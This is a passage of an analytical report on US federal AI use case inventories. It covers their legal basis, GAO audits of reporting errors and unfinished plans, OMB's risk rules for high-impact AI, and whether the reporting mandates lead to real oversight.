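# Do mandated agency reports improve government oversight of AI?

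## What a reporting mandate is and how oversight is meant to follow

A reporting mandate is a legal or executive requirement that an agency regularly produce specified information for Congress, the White House or the public. Governments impose such mandates on much of their work, and in recent years they have extended them to their own use of artificial intelligence. Since December 2020 the US government has required most federal agencies to publish a yearly list, called an AI use case inventory, of the purposes for which they plan, test or use AI. Each entry, or AI use case, is one specific purpose, such as transcribing calls or sorting claims. California, Britain and the Netherlands have set up their own registers.

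US agencies listed more than 3,000 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive (2026), a news outlet for federal managers. They classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445.

The lists may or may not change anything. A report supports usable oversight when someone with authority learns a specific fact from it and acts on that fact. A mandate is symbolic if filing the reports, or failing to file them, has no effect on what agencies do.

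The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) describes a keyword search that found more than 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws the 115th Congress passed in 2017 and 2018. Most of them specify what the report must contain, who must submit it, who receives it, when it is due, and whether it recurs. The paper also lists common complaints: reports take staff time and money, old requirements remain in force after they stop being useful, and some reports contain less than Congress asked for. Because nobody keeps a complete list of which reports are due, it can be hard even to establish that an agency is late.

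### Who reports to whom

For AI, the chain starts with the agency, which compiles its inventory, submits it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and posts a public version on its website. OMB is the White House office that writes the inventory instructions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September review of the federal government's AI requirements, states that OMB must "obtain and review" the inventories. OMB also prepares the president's budget, which gives it leverage that few other readers of the inventories have over agencies.

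The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, can recommend changes but cannot compel them. OMB officials declined to meet the auditors for the September review, and OMB did not respond to the draft GAO sent. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI requirements to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four. The other 31 remained open, meaning GAO had not yet confirmed that agencies had carried them out.

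Inspectors general work inside the departments. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Wilhelm, 2023) describes them as independent, nonpartisan officials whose posts are established by law rather than by administrative order. They report to both the department head and Congress, and they can see internal records that outsiders cannot.

Congressional committees have the strongest tools, since they can call hearings, write laws and cut funds. A 1946 law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes, directs each committee to "study all pertinent reports and data submitted to the Congress by the agencies". That wording does not cover the AI inventories, because agencies do not submit them to Congress. Committee staff have to find them on agency websites, as any journalist, researcher, advocacy group or software vendor would.

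### What the law requires, and until when

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites an executive order, a statute and an OMB memo as the legal basis for the inventory. Two other instruments complete the timeline.

| Date | Instrument | Reporting duty | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 3, 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Each agency prepares, shares and publishes a yearly inventory | No end date, but a president can revoke it |
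| December 27, 2020 | AI in Government Act | OMB issues a memo on AI; each agency then publishes a plan to comply, or a statement that it does not use AI | OMB must update the memo every two years for ten years |
| December 23, 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | OMB requires each agency to keep and publish an inventory | Five years, to about February 2028 |
| March 28, 2024 | OMB memo M-24-10 | Agencies follow new rules on AI governance and risk | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
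| April 3, 2025 | OMB memo M-25-21 | Agencies send OMB a yearly inventory and post a public version | Next update due by April 3, 2027 |

The Advancing American AI Act made the inventory a statutory duty, where previously only a president's instruction had required it. The operative text, section 7225, is short, and the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works* reproduces it in full. It gives little detail on some of the five things that a reporting provision usually specifies.

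Congress asked for the agency's AI use cases, "including current and planned uses". It defined "artificial intelligence" but not "use case", so OMB had to decide what counts as a separate use. OMB also had to decide whether office software counts, because Congress excluded common commercial products containing AI, such as word processors, from the term "artificial intelligence system", which section 7225 does not use.

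Section 7225 gave OMB's director 60 days to start requiring inventories from agency heads. It sets no date by which an agency must publish anything, so OMB sets the deadlines in practice.

The AI inventories go to other agencies and the public, but not to Congress. Congress seems to have left itself out deliberately, because elsewhere in the same Act it told OMB to brief named committees on safeguards in AI contracts and on a set of pilot projects. Another part of the same 2022 defense law created a public portal for reports to Congress. According to the Government Publishing Office, which runs the portal, a report qualifies only if a statute requires the agency to submit it to a house or committee of Congress (GPO, 2024), so AI inventories do not qualify. Section 7225 also sets no penalty for an agency that files late, badly or not at all, and it only encourages OMB to build a central public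 directory.

Section 7225 does not apply to the Department of Defense, and the Act as a whole does not apply to any part of the intelligence community. Other agencies have to publish their uses only "to the extent practicable" and in line with the rules that protect privacy, sensitive law enforcement information and national security, so they can leave a use off the public list and still comply.

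The 60 days ended on February 21, 2023, and the duty lasts five years from its start, so it expires in February 2028 at the latest. After that, the inventory would depend on Executive Order 13960 and OMB's memo. The executive branch can withdraw both by itself, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's 2023 order on AI. One possible replacement for the statute is the *American Leadership in AI Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in April 2026. It would require agencies to publish AI inventories, according to a table of AI bills from the American Action Forum, a policy institute. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

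The executive order is stronger than the statute in one respect, because Congress copied the inventory requirement but left out the duty to fix or retire applications. Section 5 of the order requires an agency to check each existing AI application against the order's principles and, within 120 days of finishing its inventory, draw up a plan to bring the application into line or retire it. Officials should then try to carry out the approved plans within 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels".

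### From report to action

A report matters only if five steps happen in order: the agency collects the facts, it publishes them, someone checks them, someone with power over the agency reads the result, and something then changes. Even if each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about one report in six would complete all five.

Oversight could fail at several points in a hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits. One of its regional offices buys software that scores claims for likely fraud, and staff hold back payment when the score is high. Headquarters compiles its AI inventory by emailing the offices, and the regional office answers that it has no AI because it bought the product as "case management". If the office does report the software, headquarters might publish an entry that reads "improves the efficiency of claims processing". This is boilerplate,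 standard wording that satisfies a reporting field without saying anything specific about the system, and readers could not learn from it that the software delays payments. If the entry does disclose that the agency tested the software, perhaps nobody asks to see the test. An inspector general might ask and discover that the software wrongly flags people who have recently moved house, but send the finding to a committee that is busy with a budget fight. Even if the committee's chair writes a letter, the agency might promise a review and keep using the software.

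The agency's website looks much the same in all five versions. There is an inventory on it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists commonly describe congressional oversight using two terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to catch and discourage violations of Congress's goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse agencies of violations and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

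The Congressional Research Service's oversight manual gives examples of both patrols and alarms. The patrols are the yearly hearings at which appropriations subcommittees question agency leaders about their budgets. The alarm is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals. News organisations and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care, and Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

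McCubbins and Schwartz were answering a common complaint that Congress neglects oversight because it does little routine inspection. They argued that alarms often work better than patrols. Patrols use scarce time on activity that is mostly in order, and they miss things because they only sample. Alarms leave the watching to people who have a stake in the outcome, and Congress steps in when those people report a problem. On this view, a committee that does little routine inspection may still be doing its job well. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) later reported that Congress oversees agencies far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But the study also treats oversight as partly a matter of symbols and signals, so a count of hearings and letters is weak evidence that any agency changed course.

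The theory does not fit AI well. An alarm depends on someone noticing a harm and knowing whom to blame. A person whose benefit payment arrives six weeks late notices the delay but has no way of knowing that software caused it. An inventory could provide that information, which is the best argument for publishing one.

An inventory mostly serves the fire-alarm model, because agencies publish it rather than send it to Congress, and outsiders are the people most likely to notice a problem in it. But McCubbins and Schwartz's definition of a fire alarm also includes a way to bring a charge and a way to obtain a remedy, and section 7225 creates neither. In its 2025 memo, OMB goes some way towards both, for high-impact AI only, by asking agencies to offer human review, appeals and a channel for public feedback where appropriate. The law also lets agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement and security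 uses, including some where a failure would do the most damage.

An inventory also helps with patrols, because an auditor needs a list of an agency's AI to draw a sample from. GAO can draw such a sample on its own authority, and OMB could draw one every year from the files it already collects.

### Judging whether a mandate works

Anyone assessing a reporting mandate can ask whether the agency filed the report on time, whether the report was complete and accurate, and whether anyone acted on it.

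Timeliness is the easiest to check, if there is a firm deadline. Accuracy takes more work, because finding omissions requires comparing the list with contracts, budget records, news coverage or the systems themselves. GAO did a version of this in December 2023, when the inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and found incomplete and inaccurate entries.

Action is the hardest to pin down. Under a strict test, an agency must have corrected, stopped or improved a named system, with some evidence that the report prompted the decision. Further paperwork alone does not count. GAO describes two of the four recommendations that agencies had carried out by July 2025. The Office of Personnel Management made an inventory of staff rotation programs and worked out how they could bring in AI expertise, and the Department of Transportation sent OMB its plans for complying with OMB's guidance.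 Both steps may be useful, but neither is a change to an AI system.

Even a real change is hard to attribute to a report. The mandate covered almost every civilian agency at once, so there is no control group of similar agencies that never had to report. The exempt agencies cannot serve as one because they do different work and do not have to publish the lists a comparison would need.

AI use and the reporting rules have also been changing at the same time. A July 2025 GAO study of generative AI, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. OMB issued memo M-24-10 between those two counts. Agencies could have been using much more AI, finding more of what they already used, or counting more of it under the new instructions. It was probably some of each, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. OMB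 changed the rules again before agencies compiled the 2025 lists.

When an official drops a doubtful project because it would have to go on the public list, the mandate has had its most complete success, but the list has no entry to show it. A rise in reported problems is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that agencies have started to look for them.

The remaining option is to trace individual cases, such as a committee letter that quotes an inventory entry, an audit that began from the inventory, or a correction that an agency dated soon after someone asked about the entry. These cases can show that a report helped in a particular instance, but they provide little evidence of how often reports help, and they over-represent instances where someone kept the correspondence.

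## The first AI inventories and plans, 2021–2023

In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their AI uses. The Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' technology heads, had to decide what each entry should contain. It published instructions and a template in October 2021. The first lists covered fiscal year 2022. GAO began auditing them in April 2022 and published the results in December 2023 as report GAO-24-105980, which is the main evidence on the quality of those lists.

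### What the council asked for

The order covered current and planned uses that were neither classified nor sensitive, and excluded research and development. The council defined a "use case" as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve, a definition it borrowed from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. Challenges are harder to count than systems. For instance, the Department of Commerce reported software that counts seabirds and seals in drone photographs, which it could fairly have listed as one use or two under this definition.

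For each use, GAO explains, the council required five kinds of information:

- the name of the use, and the agency and office responsible for it
- a contact person, with an email address
- a summary of at most 200 words, including the system's inputs and outputs
- the stage of production, chosen from a list of four
- whether to keep the entry off the public list, and if so why

The required fields did not cover whom a system affected, whether anyone had tested it, or what happened when it was wrong. If an agency listed one program that screened benefit claims and another that sorted email, only the free-text summaries would show a reader which deserved attention. For the 2023 round, the council added several dates, information about the developer, and the agency's own statement of whether the use was consistent with the 2020 order. Detailed questions about risk first appeared in the redesigned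 forms of 2024.

### What arrived

Before GAO's review, a December 2022 Stanford study, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, had already counted missing inventories and plans. But GAO had access that outside researchers lack. It could read the lists that agencies sent to OMB as well as the public ones, and could ask officials to explain them. GAO started the work on the authority of its head, without a request from a committee, and addressed the report to 25 members of Congress. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms this was a police patrol, though Congress's auditors carried it out on Congress's behalf.

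The auditors examined 23 of the 24 large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 covers. They left out the Department of Defense because they had recently reported on it separately, and they did not cover the many small agencies outside the act. They compared each list with the council's instructions, ran electronic tests for missing data, outliers and duplicates, and asked the agencies about discrepancies. They did not search contracts or budgets for AI that agencies had left off their lists. So "complete" in this audit means that an agency filled in the required fields for the uses it chose to report, and the audit can't show how many uses went unreported.

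Twenty of the agencies reported a total of 1,241 uses. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported none. The commission was exempt from the order because it is an independent regulator. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that the Small Business Administration had an internal list of 21 uses by 2024, but the agency may have had none two years earlier.

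The uses were spread very unevenly across agencies. NASA reported 390 and the Department of Commerce 285, together more than half of the total, according to the chart data GAO published with the report. The Department of Education reported one, and the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, reported four. Four seems low for a department of that size, but the order excluded sensitive uses, and outsiders can't tell how much of the low number that explains.

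Agencies cleared 888 of the 1,241 entries for public release. GAO treated an entry as public only if the agency had explicitly said so, so the other 353 include both entries that officials marked as sensitive and entries where they skipped the question. Eighteen agencies published a list. The National Science Foundation said all of its uses were internal, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) said it had identified none that it should publish, although it had reported 37 to OMB.

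Five of the 20 agencies gave complete information for every use they listed, but they had some of the shortest lists: Education reported one use, the Office of Personnel Management three, Justice four, the Social Security Administration five and the National Science Foundation six. Together they reported 19 uses, about 1.5% of the total. Every agency that reported more than six uses had gaps or errors in its list.

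### The errors and how agencies explained them

Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as the stage of production, the responsible office, a contact, or whether the entry was public. Nine gave an answer for the stage that was not on the council's list. Four had duplicate names in their inventories.

Nine agencies also reported a total of 277 research and development projects, more than a fifth of all entries. Without them the total would be 964, not the "about 1,200" uses that GAO put in its headline and other writers have repeated. Two agencies, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, listed things that turned out not to be AI. The State Department later removed 15 such entries from its list of 71. Homeland Security's inventory has a longer history of problems.

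Some of the confusion began with two federal laws that, as GAO points out, define AI differently. A 2018 defense act includes systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data. A 2020 act includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set. A fixed scoring formula arguably fits the 2020 definition but falls outside much of the 2018 one, so careful officials could disagree about whether to list it.

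The rule on research was also unclear. President Trump's order excluded research and development, but the council's guidance let agencies list a research project if it had produced something, such as a paper, or if the agency had deployed the work or planned to. The Department of Veterans Affairs pointed this out after seeing a draft of the audit, and GAO withdrew its criticism of the department for listing research. The State Department said it listed research projects because it expected them to move into use. That is close to what the guidance allowed, but GAO still counted State among the nine agencies that broke the rule. USAID said its staff had listed research by mistake.

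Veterans Affairs also contested the finding about stages. For one use it had entered "FDA approved", meaning that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had cleared the product. Officials said that none of the four choices described their systems accurately and that the list had no "other" option. GAO replied that the instructions told agencies to choose from the list and provided a separate column for comments. Both have a point. The entry may well have been true, but an approved product may be running in a hundred hospitals or in none, so the entry does not show whether the system is in use on patients.

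NASA, which had the largest list, said in its comments on the draft that it relies on its AI practitioners to report their own activities faithfully and that some information may not be available. USAID promised to collect the data in a more automated and uniform way, and the Labor Department planned to change its process before the next round.

None of these explanations suggests that agencies were hiding systems, though an audit of the submitted entries was unlikely to catch that. Most involve forms that people filled in by hand, with room for interpretation, and files that went to OMB with blanks. Much of this was easy to prevent. A drop-down menu would have stopped the irregular answers about stage, and OMB could have sorted each file to find the blanks and returned it to the agency. GAO does not report whether OMB tried to do so.

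### How many of these systems were in use?

An overseer will probably want to know first which systems in an inventory are already running, because a planned system cannot yet have harmed anyone. The duty in the 2020 order to fix or retire AI also applied to systems already deployed, so agencies and auditors needed a list of those systems to start. The council tried to supply it by asking what stage each system had reached. GAO's chart data break down the 1,241 answers by stage.

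| Stage of production | Entries |
|---|---|
| Running for under six months | 48 |
| Running for under a year | 57 |
| Running for over a year | 123 |
| Planned, not in production | 516 |
| No answer | 346 |
| An answer not on the council's list | 151 |

The three rows for running systems add up to 228, which GAO rounded to "about 200" uses under way. That figure is a minimum, because agencies skipped the question for another 346 uses. If all of those were running, the total would be 574. Another 151 uses had irregular answers. Some of these, such as "exploratory" or "research and design", probably describe work that was not in use, while "FDA approved" could be either. If all 151 were also running, the total would rise to 725. A reader of the inventories could therefore tell only that between 18% and 58% of the reported uses were operating.

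There is no good reason to narrow the range by assuming that the 346 blanks resemble the 744 entries with a proper answer. Of those 744, 31% were in production, and applying that share to the blanks would add about 106 running systems, for a total of 334. That total would be too high if officials skipped the question mostly for early ideas that had no stage yet, and too low if they skipped it mostly for old systems whose managers never replied to the email.

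GAO wrote in its summary that most of the reported uses were still in planning. That is true of the 744 entries with a proper answer, 516 of which were planned, but planned uses made up 42% of all entries.

Even the clean answers are ambiguous because the council's options overlapped. An official could truthfully list a system that had been running for three months as in production for less than six months or for less than a year. The overlap does not affect the total of 228, but nobody could use the list to find the newest systems, which arguably most need scrutiny. The council also offered no option for systems being tested on real cases or for systems that an agency had switched off.

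To check every deployed system in 2022, OMB could have started with the 228 entries that were clearly deployed, but it would have had to ask the contact person for each of another 497 entries whether the system was in use. Some agencies had also left out the contact person. A small team could perhaps have done this in a few weeks, but it would have been collecting by telephone what the inventory was supposed to have collected already.

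GAO concluded that the data were reliable enough to give a general idea of how many uses agencies had reported. That seems fair, but it is a low standard, because a rough count is of little help to anyone who wants to ask about a particular system.

### The plans agencies owed

Alongside the lists, agencies owed written plans. These were narrative documents with no form to fill in, and agencies did worse on them.

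One kind of plan covered the regulation of AI used outside government. In February 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to review how those powers apply to AI and send OMB a plan. OMB's November 2020 memo, M-21-06, required each agency to name the laws that let it regulate AI, list the AI-related information it collects from companies, describe what outside groups had told it about regulatory barriers, and list any rules it was considering.

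The duty applied only to "implementing agencies", and a committee under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy decided which agencies those were. The office told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies. Officials there said that every agency with a member on the committee was an implementing agency and should have known it, but that their office had not notified each one and no record existed of anyone else doing so. One agency told GAO that it was "likely" an implementing agency, another said that it "appears to be" one, and two did not know whether they were.

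GAO recommended that the office send agencies a list. The office's lawyer disagreed, saying that the 2019 order does not require it to communicate the designation. GAO accepted that the order contains no such requirement but answered that agencies cannot be expected to know their status if nobody tells them. I think most readers would find GAO's argument stronger, since the recommendation involved only one email to 14 recipients.

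Six of the 14 said they had authority to regulate AI, and two of the six, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Justice Department, had written the plan. The Interior Department blamed a lack of resources. Other agencies were reviewing Transportation's plan, which had no completion date. Homeland Security had set up a working group. The Agriculture Department explained that its AI work was mostly internal and took place in a research setting, but the plan was supposed to cover the department's power over AI in farming and food, not its own software.

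The other 16 agencies that GAO assessed said they had no regulatory authority over AI, and GAO recorded the requirement as not applicable to them. The 16 included the Labor Department, which enforces workplace law, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the ban on discrimination in housing. Employers use AI to screen job applicants, and landlords use it to screen tenants. Perhaps both departments read "authority over AI applications" narrowly. Still, the mandate was easy to avoid, since an agency could remove its duty to explain its powers by stating that it had none.

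The 2020 order required each agency to write a consistency plan for fixing or retiring its AI applications. This was the closest the order came to requiring agencies to change what they do. The plans were due in August 2022. By GAO's September 2023 review, ten agencies had one. The Environmental Protection Agency had an informal, unapproved document, and NASA had a plan with no steps for dealing with applications that failed the check. Eight agencies had no plan that GAO would accept, and the requirement did not apply to the three that had reported no AI.

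The result looks better when measured by the number of agencies than by the number of AI uses. The ten agencies with a proper plan had 342 of the 1,241 reported uses, or 28%. The eight without one had 505, and NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency had the other 394.

Commerce and Interior, with 350 uses between them, told GAO that they had written no plan because they had already found their uses consistent with the order. They may have been right, but both had also sent OMB lists that had missing fields and included research projects that did not belong there, so it is hard to be confident that either had examined every use closely. Education, the Treasury, Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management said that work was planned or under way, more than a year after the deadline. The General Services Administration was waiting for a new executive order and a new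 OMB memo before starting. This was somewhat reasonable given how often the rules changed, but an agency that always waits for new instructions never has to follow the current ones.

GAO checked whether the plans existed and what they contained. Its report names no application that any agency altered or retired because of one.

Agencies could not yet write the last of the plans because OMB had not issued the memo that the AI in Government Act required. The memo was supposed to include a template for agencies' plans to comply with it. A draft was due in June 2021 and the final text in September 2021. OMB published a draft in November 2023 and the final version, M-24-10, in March 2024, two and a half years late. Agencies had 180 days from the memo to publish their plans, so none were due before it appeared, and GAO marked the requirement as pending for all of them. A few agencies acted without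 the memo. NASA, for example, published a framework for ethical AI in April 2021.

OMB eventually issued the memo, and GAO found in May 2024 that it met most of the requirement but lacked a template. The omission mattered because the template was the part of the law that would have made agencies' plans comparable. GAO's note does not cover any help OMB gave later, when agencies wrote their compliance plans under the new rules.

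In GAO's overall score, ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement that applied to them. Two of the ten, Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, had reported no AI and so had almost nothing to do. Another five, Energy, Labor, State, Veterans Affairs and USAID, had errors in their inventories. GAO warns under its table that the scores show only whether an inventory existed. Only Justice, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration, with 15 reported uses among them, had AI, listed it properly and had every required plan.

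### What became of the 35 recommendations

GAO's 35 recommendations closely match the failures. Ten of the 19 agencies agreed with their recommendations, three agreed in part, four took no position, and OMB and the White House science office each rejected one recommendation. In April 2026, GAO's public page on the recommendations showed the following.

| What GAO recommended | Number | Implemented |
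|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Write or finish a plan to bring AI into line with the 2020 order or retire it | 10 | 0 |
| Review powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Steps by the Office of Personnel Management on AI staffing | 3 | 2 |
| Guidance and a public roadmap from OMB | 2 | 1 |
| Tell agencies that they are implementing agencies | 1 | 0 |

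The four successes came from three documents, none of which changed an AI system. An Office of Personnel Management memo that included an inventory of staff rotation programs satisfied two recommendations, and Transportation's plan satisfied a third. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI provided the roadmap that GAO wanted from OMB by listing OMB's tasks and deadlines. Biden signed the order before GAO published the audit, so the audit cannot have prompted it. GAO marked the roadmap recommendation as implemented in July 2024.

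GAO's notes, all from 2024, show that the 15 inventory recommendations were still open for various reasons. Seven agencies gave completion dates, the latest being January 31, 2025. Health and Human Services and Labor had sent no update. State and the Treasury were waiting for OMB's instructions for the 2024 round. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not supply it. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs supplied their 2023 inventories, but GAO found that required information was still missing. Transportation sent an inventory prepared under an earlier year's instructions, and GAO told it to update the inventory.

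Transportation's case points to a problem with GAO's recommendations. GAO had asked agencies to include all the required information, but the government kept changing the requirements. By the time an agency had corrected its 2022 list, the list was out of date, and GAO judged the next one by newer rules. Much of what was wrong with the original lists therefore stopped mattering without being fixed, such as the missing stage for 346 entries in 2022.

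The notes are old enough that the zero may be out of date. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), a July letter to Homeland Security's technology chief, lists all three of the department's recommendations from the audit as still open, although the department had expected to finish by the end of January. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, a news article from October 2026, reports that GAO found in February 2026 that the department's latest inventory did contain the required information. If so, at least one of the 15 faults has been fixed, even though GAO's page still had the recommendation open in April. Homeland Security had also carried out a separate GAO recommendation to check the accuracy of its entries before submitting them. Other agencies may have repaired their lists too, without GAO having confirmed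 it yet. So four of 35, or 11%, is best read as a minimum that counts only confirmed fixes.

Still, 11% is low. GAO usually measures the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented within five years. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), another GAO letter to Homeland Security, gives the latest rates, which were 77% across the government and 86% at Homeland Security. The AI recommendations will not be five years old until December 2028, so comparing 11% with 77% exaggerates the gap.

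A fairer comparison is with an earlier GAO audit on a similar subject, after about the same amount of time. In June 2021, GAO reported that most of the federal agencies with law enforcement officers that used facial recognition did not track which outside systems their employees were using. It recommended that 13 agencies start tracking them. GAO reports that ten of the 13 agencies had done so by November 2023, 29 months later. In April 2026, 28 months after it made the inventory recommendations, GAO had not confirmed that any of the 15 had been carried out.

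Both sets of recommendations asked agencies to keep a proper list of their own technology, and the agencies overlap, so general reluctance or incompetence can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference may come from GAO's record-keeping, if GAO has been slower to revisit the AI recommendations. Another part is probably that an AI inventory is harder to complete. An agency can set up a way to track outside facial recognition systems once and show it to the auditors, but it has to update its inventory every year and answer new questions correctly for all of its AI uses. NASA's inventory ran to 390 entries and depended on the goodwill of the people filling it in.

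## The redesigned inventories, 2024–2026

OMB redesigned the inventory in 2024, under President Biden, and again in 2025, under President Trump. The 2024 version gave agencies more standard answers to choose from and asked detailed questions about risk. An accompanying rule required agencies to stop using risky AI that lacked certain safeguards. The 2025 version kept most of this structure but shortened the form and loosened the procedure for deciding that a system is not risky.

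### The rules for risky AI

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the OMB memo behind the first redesign, known as M-24-10, defined two kinds of risky AI use. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or organisation, such as whether someone can get a benefit. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. For both kinds, agencies had to adopt minimum practices by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI until they had.

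An agency that was not following a required practice for an AI system could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year, or its chief AI officer, a post that every agency now had to fill, could waive the practice for that system after a written risk assessment. Otherwise, the agency had to stop using the system. The 2020 order was weaker because it relied on plans that many agencies never wrote.

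Nine of the practices applied to both kinds of AI. They included an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions, a review by someone who had not helped build the system, ongoing monitoring, and training for operators. Six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. These included checking whether performance differed between demographic groups, letting people choose a human instead where practicable, and notifying people when AI had led to a decision against them. These notices gave people the information they would need to raise a fire alarm about AI.

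These rules were in force only briefly. OMB replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, four months after the deadline for the safeguards.

Russell Vought, President Trump's OMB director, issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It merged the two labels into one, high-impact AI. Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices, and told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. There are now seven practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Independent review remains as part of the impact assessment. M-25-21 dropped the duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to offer an opt-out. It also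 dropped the separate check for differences between demographic groups, though the impact assessment must still cover civil rights and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

Vought also exempted pilot programs of limited scale and duration, as long as the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt in or out where possible. Young had exempted only vendor evaluations and controlled tests, and the controlled-test exemption did not cover trials in real-world conditions.

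### The form

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) has up to 47 fields for each AI use: 12 for every use, 22 that depend on the use's stage of development, and 13 about risk for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. The 2025 form has up to 32 fields. Nine of them are about risk, and OMB requires those nine only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

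Agencies fill in much of the 2025 form from menus. They select the stage of development, the topic area, the type of AI, whether the use is high-impact, whether it involves personal information, and whether to withhold it from the public. They also tick any demographic variables that the model uses. They describe in their own words the problem the AI should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs and the data behind it. Some questions combine a menu with a written answer. For example, agencies indicate whether a vendor built the system and then name the vendor.

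The risk questions changed the most.

| Risk question | 2024 | 2025 | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agency completed an impact assessment? | Yes | Yes | Menu |
| Has it tested the AI? | Yes, in real-world conditions | Yes, before deployment | Menu |
| What are the main risks or impacts, and how did it identify them? | Yes | Yes | Free text |
| Has there been an independent review? | Yes | Yes | Menu |
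| Is there a monitoring process? | Yes | Yes | Menu |
| Can affected people appeal? | Yes | Yes | Menu |
| How has it consulted users, the public or affected groups? | Yes | Yes | Pick from a list |
| Has it asked for an extension? | Yes | No | Menu |
| Can the AI act without direct human involvement? | Yes | No | Menu |
| Does the AI inform decisions that could harm someone? | Yes | No | Menu |
| How does it tell people that they are dealing with AI? | Yes | No | Pick from a list |
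| What has it done about disparities between demographic groups? | Yes | No | Free text |
| Can people opt out? | Yes | No | Menu |
| Has it trained the operators? | No | Yes | Menu |
| Is there a fail-safe? | No | Yes | Menu |

Menus of set answers fix some of the problems with the first inventories. Readers can now filter the spreadsheet for deployed high-impact systems that have no appeal process, and a "no" in that column is a specific fact that a committee could act on. A "yes" is less useful, because an agency that says it tested a system does not have to report the results. The form also has a field for a link to the system's privacy assessment but not to its AI impact assessment, so readers who want more detail have to ask the agency for the document.

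OMB also improved the question about stage of development. Its 2024 list replaced the overlapping choices of 2022 with five separate stages, from "initiated" to "retired". GAO's July 2025 study, *Generative AI Use and Management*, gives a stage for all 282 generative AI uses in 11 agencies' inventories. In 2022, 28% of all entries had no stage listed. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because GAO had gone back to the agencies about the generative AI uses.

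OMB's change to the reporting of retired systems was less helpful. In 2024 agencies had to keep retired uses on the list and give the date of retirement. In 2025 they report a retired use once, without a date, and can then drop it. Neither version requires agencies to explain why they stopped using a system. About 9% of the 2025 entries, roughly 325 systems, are retired uses. Some agencies may have retired systems for failing to meet the safeguards, which would be the clearest evidence that the mandate works, but the inventory doesn't distinguish those systems from ones whose contracts ran out.

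Outsiders also know less about what is missing from the public list. The 2024 rules required agencies to publish yearly totals for the uses they withheld, including how many affected rights or safety. OMB's 2025 instructions require totals only for withheld uses that have a waiver. In both years, OMB told agencies to remove only sensitive details where possible, and barred them from withholding a use to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. The Department of Justice (2025) said it had favored partial release over full withholding in 2024. It reported four uses in the first inventory and 240 in the 2024 one, so the public had not been able to see many of its uses before.

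### How many uses agencies reported

OMB originally set a December 2, 2025 deadline for agencies to post their 2025 inventories online. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the administration moved the deadline to January 28, 2026, because of the 43-day government shutdown. OMB's instructions still contain a reference to the old deadline. Some agencies missed the new deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency first posted its inventory on February 10, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), and posted revised files in April and May.

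In April 2026 OMB published a combined file with 3,611 uses. Government Executive reported this as a 105% increase on 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop reported nearly 70%, because the two outlets used different OMB totals for 2024. Several agencies had missed the deadline when OMB published its first combined list in December 2024, as FedScoop explained. By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had reached 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The later total is the better baseline, and gives an increase of 69%, because using the earlier one counts late submissions as growth in AI.

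The uses that NASA and the Department of Energy reported show why even 69% is a poor measure of how much the government's use of AI grew.

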